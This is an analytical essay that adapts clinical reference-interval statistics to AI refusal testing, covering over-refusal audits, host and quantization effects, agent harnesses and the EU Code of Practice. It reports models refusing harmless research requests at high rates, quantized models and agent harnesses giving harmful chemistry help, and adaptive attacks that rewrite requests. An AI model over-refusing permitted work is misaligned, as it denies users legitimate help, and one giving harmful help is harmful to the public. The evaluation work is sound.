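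Partitioning tests only compare groups that somebody has already thought of, so none of them would have discovered this. *Establishment of reference intervals for hematological parameters of adult population*, a study of blood counts in western Saudi Arabia, used Ichihara's ratio to compare its volunteers by sex and age. This comparison can't reveal a difference caused by a gene that nobody recorded.

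Two groups can also differ because of something other than the label that separates them. In a study of 420 healthy people that Ichihara and Boyd describe, women had more of the antibody IgG than men. But smokers had less IgG than nonsmokers, and far more of the men smoked. Among smokers and nonsmokers separately, men and women had similar levels. Using a separate interval for each sex would have treated an effect of smoking as an effect of sex.

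A developer's name is a label that stands in for training data, refusal rules, filters and much else, any of which can change from one model to the next.

### Whether developers differ consistently

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* is the audit that comes closest to testing this. Al Hasan and Biswas sent four collections of requests to 21 open models at temperature 0. The most useful collection for studying over-refusal is OR-Bench, which contains 80,359 harmless requests that look harmful and 655 that are harmful. Llama 3.3 70B classified each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and a Qwen model served as a second judge.

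Three of the 22 models in the audit's full results have over-refusal rates on OR-Bench below the audit's stated minimum of 0.26%. Mistral 7B has the lowest, at 0.04%. Airavata, a model from India, has the highest, at 40.70%, but still answered 11.7% of the harmful requests unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B had an over-refusal rate of only 0.26% but complied with 29.7% of the harmful requests. Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures, with 0.80% over-refusal and 0.16% harmful compliance.

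Across the models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.032), but Airavata is so far from the rest that it largely determines this result. Without it, the correlation between the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.38, which suggests that cautious models may well comply somewhat less with harmful requests. With so few models, the true correlation could still be zero, but the audit's conclusion that one rate carries essentially no information about the other is too strong.

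The audit's other main conclusion is that models from the same family behave more alike than models from different families. If so, a developer's existing models would be a reasonable guide to its next one. The statistical test compares three generations of small Llama models with three of Qwen on their refusals of harmless requests from the ToxiGen collection.

| Family | First model | Second model | Third model |
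|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (2 7B, 3 8B, 3.1 8B) | 6.62% | 17.08% | 8.61% |
| Qwen (1.5 7B, 2 7B, 2.5 7B) | 3.24% | 2.67% | 3.32% |

The Qwen models are very similar to one another, but the Llama models vary more. The audit describes a rise from 6.62% to 8.61% for Llama but omits the 17.08% in between. As the audit acknowledges, the difference between the families is not statistically significant for over-refusal (*p* = 0.07) or harmful compliance (*p* = 0.14). On OR-Bench, the four Llama models range from 0.26% to 11.12%. Of the other 18 models, only one is above that range and three are below it, so an interval for Llama would be nearly as wide as one for all 22 models.

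Harris and Boyd's test also works poorly for small groups, as these six models show. For Llama against Qwen, *z* is 2.4, but with three models per group the critical value is only 3 × √(3/120) = 0.47. Under the test, the two groups would therefore get separate intervals, even though the difference could easily be due to chance. Whenever the groups have fewer than about 51 members each, the critical value is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. This rarely affects a laboratory with hundreds of volunteers, but it would nearly always affect comparisons of AI models. Cho and colleagues avoided the problem by testing for significance first, and people testing models should do the same.

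Some apparent differences between developers may come from the judge. The audit's two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (*r* = 0.990) but not on harmful compliance (*r* = 0.356). Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% with the Llama judge and 1.12% with the Qwen judge. A tenfold difference would be enough to make groups of models appear to need separate intervals when they don't.

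### One developer that stands out

*RefusalBench* has stronger evidence that a developer can matter, at least for requests about biology. It contains 141 requests for help with protein research, in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats the same task with increasingly dangerous proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a serious germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. In May 2026, the researchers sent each request five times to 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

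After controlling for the type of task and the level of risk, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. If another developer's model refuses a request 10% of the time, its odds of refusal are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 21 gives 21 to 9, which is a refusal rate of 70%.

The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio is 14.6 to 30.3 if each request counts as an independent observation, and 5.7 to 77.6 if each model does. The second interval is the right one here because a reference population consists of models, not requests, and it still shows a large effect.

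But this effect comes from one developer and doesn't show that developers in general form natural groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of harmless requests, while its GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 4.3%. Grouping by country worked no better. The study found no significant difference between American and Asian models (*p* = 0.39), and refusal rates among the Asian models ranged from 0% to 91.5%. Even among Anthropic's models, three refused about a third of the harmless requests, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%.

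The researchers suspect that the effect comes partly from outside the models, so they attribute it to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, and not necessarily to the models' training. Of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals, 99.8% received the same reason code, "safety policy", which looks more like a few standard responses than a separate decision each time. If a filter is responsible, partitioning by developer would repeat the mistake of partitioning by ethnicity. The Anthropic group would include models without the filter and leave out other developers' models with a similar one.

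A refusal rate also gives little information about whether a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* measures this with Youden's *J*, the refusal rate for the riskiest requests minus the rate for the harmless ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses both kinds at the same rate scores 0.

| Model | All requests refused | Harmless | Riskiest | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
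| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Kimi refuses the most and barely distinguishes between the two kinds of request. Grok ranks only seventh for refusals but has the best *J*. An interval for the overall refusal rate would hide this, because a model could fall in the middle of the interval while refusing mostly the wrong requests.

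*J* has its own weakness, because even the riskiest of these requests are framed as legitimate research, and it's debatable whether a model should refuse them. The researchers also wrote 15 requests openly aimed at causing harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, and its *J* rises to 0.92, the second highest, when they replace the riskiest research requests. So a tester has to define which requests a model should refuse before using *J* for a reference interval.

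### Whether size matters

The results for model size differ between studies. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same developer. The OR-Bench rates come from the audit, and the biology rates come from *RefusalBench*. The political rates come from Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), who sent seven models 3,600 politically sensitive requests in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*

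| Requests | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, OR-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B: 3.67% refused | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.26% |
| Harmless, OR-Bench | Qwen 2.5 7B: 0.80% | Qwen 2.5 72B: 0.32% |
| Harmless, OR-Bench | DeepSeek-R1-7B: 0.26% | DeepSeek-R1-32B: 0.13% |
| Harmless, biology | GPT-5.4 Mini: 4.3% | GPT-5.5: 57.9% |
| Harmless, biology | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: 0.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 3.8% |
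| Political | Llama 3.1 8B: 63.1% | Llama 3.3 70B: 32.5% |

(OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, but they sell Mini and Flash Lite as the small versions.)

The larger models refused fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench and more on *RefusalBench*. Yadav and colleagues, who tested political requests, concluded that size had no effect. Their two smallest models, OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, refused 21% and 63% of the requests, while the five larger models all refused between 20% and 39%. Harmful compliance on OR-Bench did not change consistently with size either. It fell from 29.7% to 15.7% between the two DeepSeek models but rose from 0.5% to 4.4% between the two Llama models.

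These results don't have to contradict one another. A larger model may be better at recognizing that a question about killing a computer process is harmless, which would reduce its refusals on OR-Bench. But it may also be able to give more help with dangerous biology, so a developer might restrict it more. The effect of size would then depend on the subject. None of these studies tested that explanation.

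Model size also tends to vary with other factors, such as training. Llama 3.3 70B is both larger and newer than Llama 3.1 8B, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models in *aiXamine* and report trade-offs between size, distillation, training methods and architecture. To separate these factors, a tester would need something like the IgG analysis, with enough models of every size from every developer and period. The ideal comparison would use a single family of models that one developer trained in the same way at many sizes. Until such results exist for over-refusal, a curve over model size would mostly reflect which models were in the sample.

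### Could a separate interval excuse unsafe behavior?

The main objection to partitioning by developer is that it could make one developer's unsafe behavior count as normal. The two DeepSeek models in the audit answered 15.7% and 29.7% of harmful requests unsafely, so an interval built only from DeepSeek models might count a 20% rate as normal. Every statistical test for partitioning could support this split, because the tests measure only whether groups differ, not whether the difference is acceptable. The more a developer's models differed from the rest, the stronger the statistical case would be for judging them only against one another.

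The same thing could happen with over-refusal. The four Anthropic models in *RefusalBench* refused between 32% and 77% of harmless research requests. Compared only with them, a new model that refused half would look normal, even though a biologist might find it too restrictive.

A group should get its own interval only if its difference has a known and harmless cause. Duffy-null people qualify because doctors know which gene lowers their neutrophil counts, and because the evidence that this is harmless comes from infections and bone marrow rather than from the counts themselves. Smokers differ from nonsmokers in IgG, and the cause is known, but they don't qualify because a separate interval would make an effect of smoking look healthy. It would be better to exclude them from the reference population.

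By this rule, a developer's name never justifies a separate interval, because it isn't a cause. DeepSeek's compliance with harmful requests is also unlikely to have a harmless cause. The larger of DeepSeek's two models started as Qwen 2.5 32B, and Alibaba's own chat version of that model gave no unsafe answers to the same requests. The difference therefore probably comes from DeepSeek's training, and the test is meant to detect unsafe answers.

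Model size doesn't justify separate intervals, for a similar reason. If a small model refuses harmless questions because it misinterprets them, users still don't get answers, even though the cause is known. An interval that varies with size could show that the model is typical of small models, but not that it is healthy. In the same way, stiff joints aren't healthy at 80 just because most people of that age have them.

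A known cause can still help explain an abnormal result. The blood thinner warfarin makes patients' blood clot slowly, and the laboratory flags this as abnormal rather than giving these patients their own reference interval. The doctor knows about the warfarin and compares the result with the target for the treatment. Similarly, a tester could flag a high refusal rate on biology requests and note that the developer uses a strict filter. Whether the filter prevents enough harm to justify the burden on researchers is a separate question.

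Evidence that a cause is harmless will be hard to get for AI models, and the developer, who knows most about the causes, also has the most to gain from calling them harmless. Under this rule, testers who insist on good evidence might end up with no partitions and flag some sound models unnecessarily. For harmful compliance, that seems better than partitioning wrongly, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a partition that hides unsafe behavior could hurt users. Over-refusal is less dangerous, so testers could reasonably accept weaker evidence there.

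## Whether an interval holds at another host or deployment

The Children's Hospital Zagreb needed reference intervals for ferritin and 11 hormones. Setting its own would have meant taking blood from many healthy children, so it borrowed intervals from CALIPER, a Canadian project that had tested healthy children in the community. These intervals could have been wrong for Zagreb because the hospital's analyzer might have given different results for the same blood than the Canadian one, or because Croatian children might have had different hormone levels from Canadian children. Laboratories check for these problems separately, and anyone moving an over-refusal interval from one host to another would have to do the same.

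### The same samples measured twice

To compare two methods, a laboratory measures the same samples with both. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* recommends at least 40 people whose results cover a wide range. The laboratory then fits a line to the pairs of results:

new result = *a* + *b* × old result.

If the squared correlation *r*² is at least 0.7, the slope *b* is close to 1 and the offset *a* is small, the laboratory can keep the old interval. If the correlation is high but *b* is too far from 1 or *a* is too large to ignore, the laboratory converts each limit with the equation new = *a* + *b* × old. For example, if *a* is 2 and *b* is 1.1, an old interval of 10 to 50 becomes 13 to 57. If the correlation is low, the limits can't be converted, because two people with the same old result can get very different new ones.

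CLSI lets laboratories use fresh samples from any patients, healthy or sick, because this comparison tests the methods, not the people. Samples from sick patients can even help by extending the range of results.

The Zagreb hospital could skip this step because CALIPER had published intervals for the same type of analyzer. It still had to check whether the intervals fitted Croatian children.

### Twenty people from the new site

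For verification, the laboratory tests 20 local people who meet the criteria for reference individuals and accepts the borrowed interval if no more than two results fall outside it. Guidance differs on what to do if more than two do. Under the electrophysiology guide, the laboratory tests a second group of 20 if three or four results fall outside, and accepts the interval if no more than two of the new results do. If five or more fall outside in the first group, or three or more in the second, it has to look for the cause. The flowchart in CLSI's implementation guide has no second round. Lopez, Bertier and colleagues (2019), in *Classical pathway activity C3c, C4 and C1-inhibitor protein reference intervals determination*, also tested a second group, but rejected the interval if five or more of the 40 results from both groups fell outside.

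Twenty people are few, so each version of the rule makes many mistakes. If a share *p* of healthy local people truly fall outside the interval, the chance that the first group passes is

Σ C(20, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), for *k* = 0, 1 and 2.

The table gives this chance and the corresponding figures for the two-round versions.

| True share outside the interval | One round | Second round after three or four | Fewer than five of 40 |
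|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the interval fits) | 92% accepted | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 68% | 87% | 76% |
| 20% | 21% | 29% | 22% |

When 10% of healthy people fall outside the interval, it flags twice as many as it should, but it still passes a single round about two times in three. Adding a second round rejects fewer good intervals but accepts more bad ones. Testing a larger group helps much more. With 100 people and a limit of nine outside, the laboratory would accept an interval that fits 97% of the time, one with 10% outside 45% of the time, and one with 20% outside almost never.

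The rule also can't detect an interval that is too wide, because it counts only the results that fall outside.

### Three borrowed intervals, two rejections

In *Verification of the Canadian Laboratory Initiative on Paediatric Reference Intervals*, Zrinski Topić and Leniček Krleža (2020) tested 51 hormone intervals at a hospital in Zagreb, using blood from 295 children. Most hormones had several intervals, for different ages and sexes. For 40 intervals, every result was inside. For nine, one or two results were outside. The remaining two had three results outside and needed a second group of 20, whose results were all inside. The hospital adopted all 51 intervals.

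For 40 of the 51 intervals, none of the 20 children fell outside. If 5% of healthy children really fell outside each interval, there would be a 36% chance of finding none among 20, so one would expect this for only about 18 intervals. The difference is partly because the researchers replaced statistical outliers with other children before they counted. The Canadian intervals may also include variation that the Croatian samples lacked, because the Croatian children fasted and gave blood between 8 and 10 in the morning, while the Canadian children gave it at any time of day and didn't have to fast. For cortisol, a hormone that rises and falls during the day, the Canadian interval for ages 1 to 12 was 60 to 353 nmol/L, but the Croatian results ran only from 113 to 294. An interval that is too wide passes the test easily, but a sick child's result may also fall inside it.

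Verification can also fail clearly. *Verification of harmonized reference intervals in Croatia* checked the national intervals for adults, most of which date from 2004. All the blood-count and clotting intervals passed, as did those for 25 of 27 chemical tests, but the intervals for calcium and the enzyme alkaline phosphatase failed twice. For women under 50, the lower limit for the enzyme was 54 U/L. Ten of the first 20 healthy women tested in Zagreb were below it, as were nine of the next 20. The laboratory then tried an interval of 33 to 98 U/L, tied to the international reference method, and at most one woman in each group fell outside it. The fault was therefore probably in the old interval rather than in the sample of women. The laboratory could not have inferred this from the number of results outside the old interval alone.

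Lopez and colleagues, at Lille University Hospital, rejected a manufacturer's interval for a test of the complement system, a group of immune proteins. They tested hospital patients without any disease known to affect the test. Three of the first 20 were above the interval's upper limit of 71.4 U/mL, as were four of the next 20. The researchers then calculated a new interval of 35.4 to 76.3 U/mL from 386 patients. If the results follow a bell curve, as the researchers found, these limits imply that only about 8% of the patients were outside the manufacturer's interval. A laboratory using the one-round rule would accept such an interval about four times in five, so the Lille laboratory was partly lucky to notice the difference.

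### What counts as the method for a model

In a test of over-refusal, the individuals are models, and the method includes the requests, the settings and the judge. The host can be part of the method or part of the individual, depending on what the interval describes.

If the interval describes bare models, the host is part of the measuring conditions, like the analyzer in a clinical lab. The tester should run at least 40 models at both hosts, compare the pairs of refusal rates, and convert the limits if the relationship is regular. These models don't have to be sound, so they are much easier to find than reference models. If a new host's filter blocks an extra 3% of harmless requests whichever model receives them, the interval of 1% to 11.5% from the worked example with 59 invented models becomes roughly 4% to 14.5%.

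If the interval describes deployments, the host is part of what it describes. A filter that raises refusals is a real property of the deployments at that host, and correcting for it would hide what users experience. In this case, the tester needs to verify the interval with 20 sound deployments from the new host. These should run on different models where possible, because the percentages in the table above assume independent results, and twenty chatbots that share one model could all fall inside the interval or all fall outside it.

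Running one model at two hosts gives only one pair of results, which isn't enough to verify an interval at the second host. Suppose a model refuses 3% of harmless requests at one host and 7% at another. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the hosts run the model differently. Both rates are inside the interval of 1% to 11.5%, but nobody knows where other sound models would fall at the second host. Even identical rates wouldn't verify the interval there, since the second host might have a filter that doesn't affect this particular model but does affect others.

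Such a comparison is still useful to a customer choosing a host for one particular model, and it is mostly what testers have done so far.

### One model, many hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can host them. In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company describes how it checks whether these hosts run the models properly. It sends each host the same 4,000 requests and records when the model calls a tool, meaning that it asks other software to do something such as run a search. It then compares these decisions with those of the same model on its own service. Agreement is measured by

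F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of requests on which both call a tool, *FP* the number on which only the host's model does, and *FN* the number on which only Moonshot's does. The verifier also records how many of the tool calls have the correct format.

Even a perfect host would score below 100%, because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot therefore tested its own service several times. For the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, the scores averaged 84% and the lowest was 82.71%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. In November 2025, 12 of the 14 other hosts and software packages passed. The table shows some of the results.

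| Host | Agreement (F1) | Tool calls | Correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | the standard | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

Groq's calls were all correctly formatted, but Groq often made them on different requests than Moonshot did. Together had the opposite problem. A host's results can also change from one model to the next. Novita and Chutes both passed with the September version, but with Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model, Novita fell just below the mark and Chutes fell well below it.

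The pass mark resembles a reference limit but comes from repeated runs of one model at one host. It therefore accounts for that model's randomness but not for differences between sound models.

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes how the same weights can behave very differently across deployments. vLLM is free software that many hosts use to run models. When the engineer first ran Kimi K2 on it, the model made only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main cause was that the prompts lacked the final marker that tells the model its turn has begun. Without it, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. Fixing this and another formatting error raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's service blocks these with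 an extra component, so the model's "official" behavior also depends partly on the host.

Moonshot AI later expanded the project. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks: whether the host enforces the right settings, two tests with images, a mathematics exam, the tool-call test and a programming test. The company explains that wrong sampling settings often caused the poor scores users complained about, and that long mathematical answers reveal damage from compression that short tests miss. None of the six checks measures safety, so a host could pass them all and still have changed how often the model refuses. A missing marker that stops a model from replying properly would presumably also affect its refusals, but Moonshot has published no figures on this.

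In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosts of open-weight models in the last three months of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service that directs customers' requests to different hosts. Most of the prices listed in the paper for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own price. Hosts differed much more in speed, in how much text they would accept at once, and in how they reported errors. The researchers conclude that a model's name doesn't describe the service a customer gets. Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that hosts differ, but Moonshot's results also suggest that they do.

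This study didn't measure safety either. The researchers list safety filters and compression among the things a host may change, and they don't claim that hosts advertising the same model run identical weights. For that question, they point to Model Equality Testing, an earlier statistical method by Gao and colleagues. The tester collects answers from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, then uses a two-sample test to assess whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

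Testers could use such a test to detect that a host has altered a model, even if the host denies it. But a difference in the distribution of answers may not affect safety, and with enough answers the test will detect trivial differences, so testers need to measure refusals separately when a host fails. If a host passes, it has probably kept the model's ordinary behavior, though the result covers only the kinds of prompts tested.

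### Compression

Hosts often quantize a model, storing its parameters with fewer bits to save memory. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a quantized model that still writes well also still refuses harmful requests. The study covered 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

In nine versions, quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. A host that checked only the quality of the answers would have approved all nine. Seven of the 11 versions made with the two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, were among these nine. The worst was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68. Refusal rates fell less in larger models, but two 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B still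 had drops of 12 and 16 points.

Errors by the judge probably don't explain these results. Kadadekar had a second, stronger model relabel 11,470 answers, and none of the faulty versions changed category. Compression also isn't always harmful. The three mildest levels changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in every model tested, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models refuse more.

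Mild compression therefore looks like a small change of method that a tester could probably ignore when applying a reference interval, at least for small models. Strong compression affected some models far more than others, so no single correction to the limits would suit them all. Testers could not tell which case applied unless hosts disclosed how they compress a model. The measured models are much smaller than the ones most people use, and larger models may tolerate compression better.

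### Filters and instructions

A host can also put a filter in front of a model. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, separates two kinds of refusal for this reason. In a model-level refusal, the model writes that it can't help. In a system-level refusal, the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. The commercial models in the benchmark showed signs of working safety filters, but the open-source models didn't.

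This matters when an open-weight model moves between hosts. Training travels with the weights, but a filter stays with the host.

Filters also make refusals harder to count. The example measurand for over-refusal excluded empty answers as technical failures, which is sensible for bare models. At a host with a filter, an empty answer may be a refusal, and excluding it would make the host look more permissive than it is. Li and colleagues found that some hosts return an empty answer with a success code when something has gone wrong, so an outside tester can't tell such a fault from a block. The best available check is probably to send a harmless request that contains alarming words several times, along with similar requests that don't contain them. A faulty connection should fail on both kinds about equally often, while a filter should mostly stop the ones with alarming words.

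Instructions can also have large effects, as *RefusalBench* showed by rewording system prompts. A company that deploys a model writes its own system prompt, so two deployments at the same host can differ as much as deployments at different hosts.

### Tools and agents

The most direct evidence on deployments comes from models working as scientific agents. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four recent GPT models, each on its own and in five agent harnesses. A harness is the set of instructions, tools and software that lets a model carry out a task in several steps. The researchers sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model in each setup, three times each, and counted an attack as successful if at least one of the three answers was harmful.

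The table gives the change in this rate, in percentage points, when the researchers asked for harmful help directly, without any trick.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

With 50 requests, each one is worth 2 percentage points, so the small changes could easily be chance. Chance couldn't explain the large changes, such as GPT-5.2 going from giving harmful help on 2% of the requests on its own to 72% inside DrugAgent.

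A tester can't convert the limits for these harnesses as a laboratory could for a new analyzer, because the harnesses didn't shift every model in a regular way. DrugAgent shifted one model by 70 points and another by none. The results were even less regular under an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's answers. CACTUS reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36% but raised it against GPT-5.5 from 2% to 60%. Across the four models, the squared correlation between the rates with and without CACTUS is about 0.07, and a laboratory would want at least 0.7. Four models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but nothing in these figures suggests that testing more models would show a stronger one.

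No harness affected GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the four, when the requests were direct, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it on 2% of requests without a harness and on 8% to 30% with one. The result on direct requests might mean that developers are getting better at making safety training hold up inside agents, though the adaptive attack results weaken that interpretation.

Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the change comes from the harness's instructions, tools, extra context or repeated calls to the model, and they call for experiments that vary these one at a time. They also recommend testing the bare model alongside every agent, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a weakness came from the model or the harness. This is what laboratories call a paired comparison. It is a good way to find a faulty harness, but it doesn't give an expected range for agents, which would need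 its own reference population of sound agents.

On this evidence, a tester shouldn't apply an interval for bare models to agents. Using one host's interval at another seems much more reasonable if both run the same bare models with mild compression and no filter, though someone would still have to measure refusals to confirm that the interval holds.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

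European regulators already let developers carry a safety finding from one model to another. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to the most advanced models and covers what the law calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, dates from July 10, 2025, and gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

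A developer that follows the Code normally has to let qualified outside evaluators test each of these models. It can skip this for a given risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The developer makes this comparison itself, under conditions the Code sets. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists two other exemptions. The developer doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model, or give outside evaluators free access to the model if they can use an equivalently safe model instead.

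The comparison starts from a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

1. It has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or it was on the market before the Code came out.
2. The developer knows enough about how the model works, what it can do and what safeguards it has. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
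3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. On up-to-date, inexpensive benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
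3. No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, tools or tendencies, could be expected to raise the risk materially.

Under the Code, developers should also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

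The talk *The EU Code of Practice* illustrates the rule with Anthropic's small, medium and large models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A developer that trained all three together could show that the largest is safe and apply similar safeguards to the others.

The table compares these conditions with a laboratory's.

| | Laboratory | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over | The limits of an interval | The finding that a risk is acceptable |
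| Where it comes from | At least 120 reference individuals | One reference model |
| Evidence that measurements agree | At least 40 samples measured both ways, or a comparable method | Benchmark scores no higher than the reference model's |
| Evidence that the new case is alike | 20 local reference individuals | No materially different route to harm and no known difference that raises the risk |
| Allowance for error | Up to two of the 20 outside | A "sufficiently wide safety margin", with no figure |
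| When to check again | After a change in method or population, with no fixed schedule | Within six months if the reference model loses its status |

The Code compares one model with another rather than with a population, so its reference model is closer to AILuminate's comparator than to a reference interval. The comparison is also one-sided, because the Code accepts any model that is safer than the reference, while a laboratory checks whether two groups are alike.

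That makes sense for risks that depend on capability. If experts have shown that a large model can't give useful help with a weapon, a weaker model from the same developer probably can't either, regardless of what it refuses. The reasoning fails for behavior such as refusal, where a smaller or weaker model can easily be worse. In Kadadekar's study, one 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B had the same quality score as the original, but its refusal rate for harmful requests was 21 points lower. The condition about known differences covers only those that somebody knows about or could reasonably foresee, so it should cover such a change only if the developer has measured refusals in both versions.

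*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* concludes that one model is reasonably representative of others that the same developer trained for safety in the same way. This supports the Code's approach, but only weakly, because the measured difference between model families was not statistically significant.

The Code's rule is probably weakest in its treatment of older models. A model on the market before July 10, 2025 can serve as a reference without a completed assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. This is like admitting a person to a reference population because they have no known illness, and in the troponin studies, many such people failed a closer examination. The provision will matter less as those models age, since a new model can rely on an old one only if the new model's scores are no higher.

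The Code's safety chapter also applies to models, not to the products people build with them, although it asks developers to consider how others may use a model, including with tools. Given the DrugAgent results, a finding that two bare models are equally safe shouldn't reassure anyone who plans to use them in an agent. The company that builds the agent would have to run the tests again on both the agent and the bare model to compare them.

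## Judging a model against its own past

Healthy adults have between about 4 and 11 billion white blood cells per liter of blood, but most people's counts stay within a much narrower range. American Scientist's *Redefining Normal* (2025) gives 4.5 to 7 and 7.5 to 10 as typical personal ranges. If someone with the lower range goes from 5 to 10, their count has doubled, but the laboratory will report both results as normal. A tester who compares a language model only with other models could similarly overlook a large change in that model's behavior.

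### The index of individuality and the reference change value

In 1974 Eugene Harris, who later helped design the partitioning test, introduced the index of individuality. It compares how much one person's results vary with how much people differ from one another:

index = √(CVa² + CVi²) / CVg.

Each CV is a standard deviation expressed as a percentage of the average. CVa is the variation from the measurement itself, CVi is the variation within one person, and CVg is the variation between people's averages. By the usual guide values, a population interval is least useful when the index is below 0.6 and most useful when it is above 1.4. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* (Flatland, Baral and Freeman, 2020) follows newer veterinary guidelines that invert the fraction, so a high index in that paper corresponds to a low one here.

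When the index is low, a doctor can learn more by comparing a result with the same patient's previous one. The reference change value is the smallest difference that counts as a real change:

RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²).

The √2 accounts for variation in both results, and the 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The table applies both formulas to figures from *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* (Røys, Viste and colleagues, 2025).

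| Test | CVa | CVi | CVg | Index | Reference change value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 3.0% | 4.4% | 16.0% | 0.33 | 15% |
| Phosphate | 1.7% | 9.5% | 13.6% | 0.71 | 27% |
| Cortisol (men) | 4.4% | 15.1% | 11.7% | 1.34 | 44% |

Suppose a patient's creatinine rises from 0.7 to 1.0 mg/dL. The hospital data in the same study imply a population interval of about 0.54 to 1.26, so both results are normal. But the rise is 43%, almost three times the reference change value, and a doctor should find out what has happened to the kidneys.

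Laboratories also use the formula to catch errors, such as swapped samples. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* uses 2.58 in place of 1.96, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to 1% and gives a limit of 19% for creatinine.

The reference change value controls only false alarms. *Reference change values and power functions* points out that doctors also need to know how likely they are to miss a real change. If the true change equals the reference change value, the measured difference will exceed that value only about half the time.

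The guide values for the index are also open to dispute. *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) found that the index makes no difference when a doctor takes a single sample to detect a change of a given absolute size, because only the size of the change relative to the population's spread matters. A low index therefore doesn't make the population interval worse, but it does mean that comparing the result with the person's own past would work much better.

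The index does matter when a doctor repeats an abnormal test. If the index is very low, the second result will be close to the first and add no information. The same would be true of a sound model whose usual over-refusal rate is slightly above the upper limit. Testing it again could rule out bad luck, but it would probably fail again, and the tester still wouldn't know whether anything was wrong with the model.

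### Personal intervals

*Redefining Normal* applied machine learning to 20 years of routine blood counts to estimate set points, the levels that a person's body tends to maintain, for more than 50,000 patients. Personal ranges were about a third as wide as the population's. CLP Magazine reports that one healthy patient's set points could be distinguished from those of 98% of other healthy adults. Using the set points to interpret new results improved the diagnosis of iron deficiency, chronic kidney disease and an underactive thyroid.

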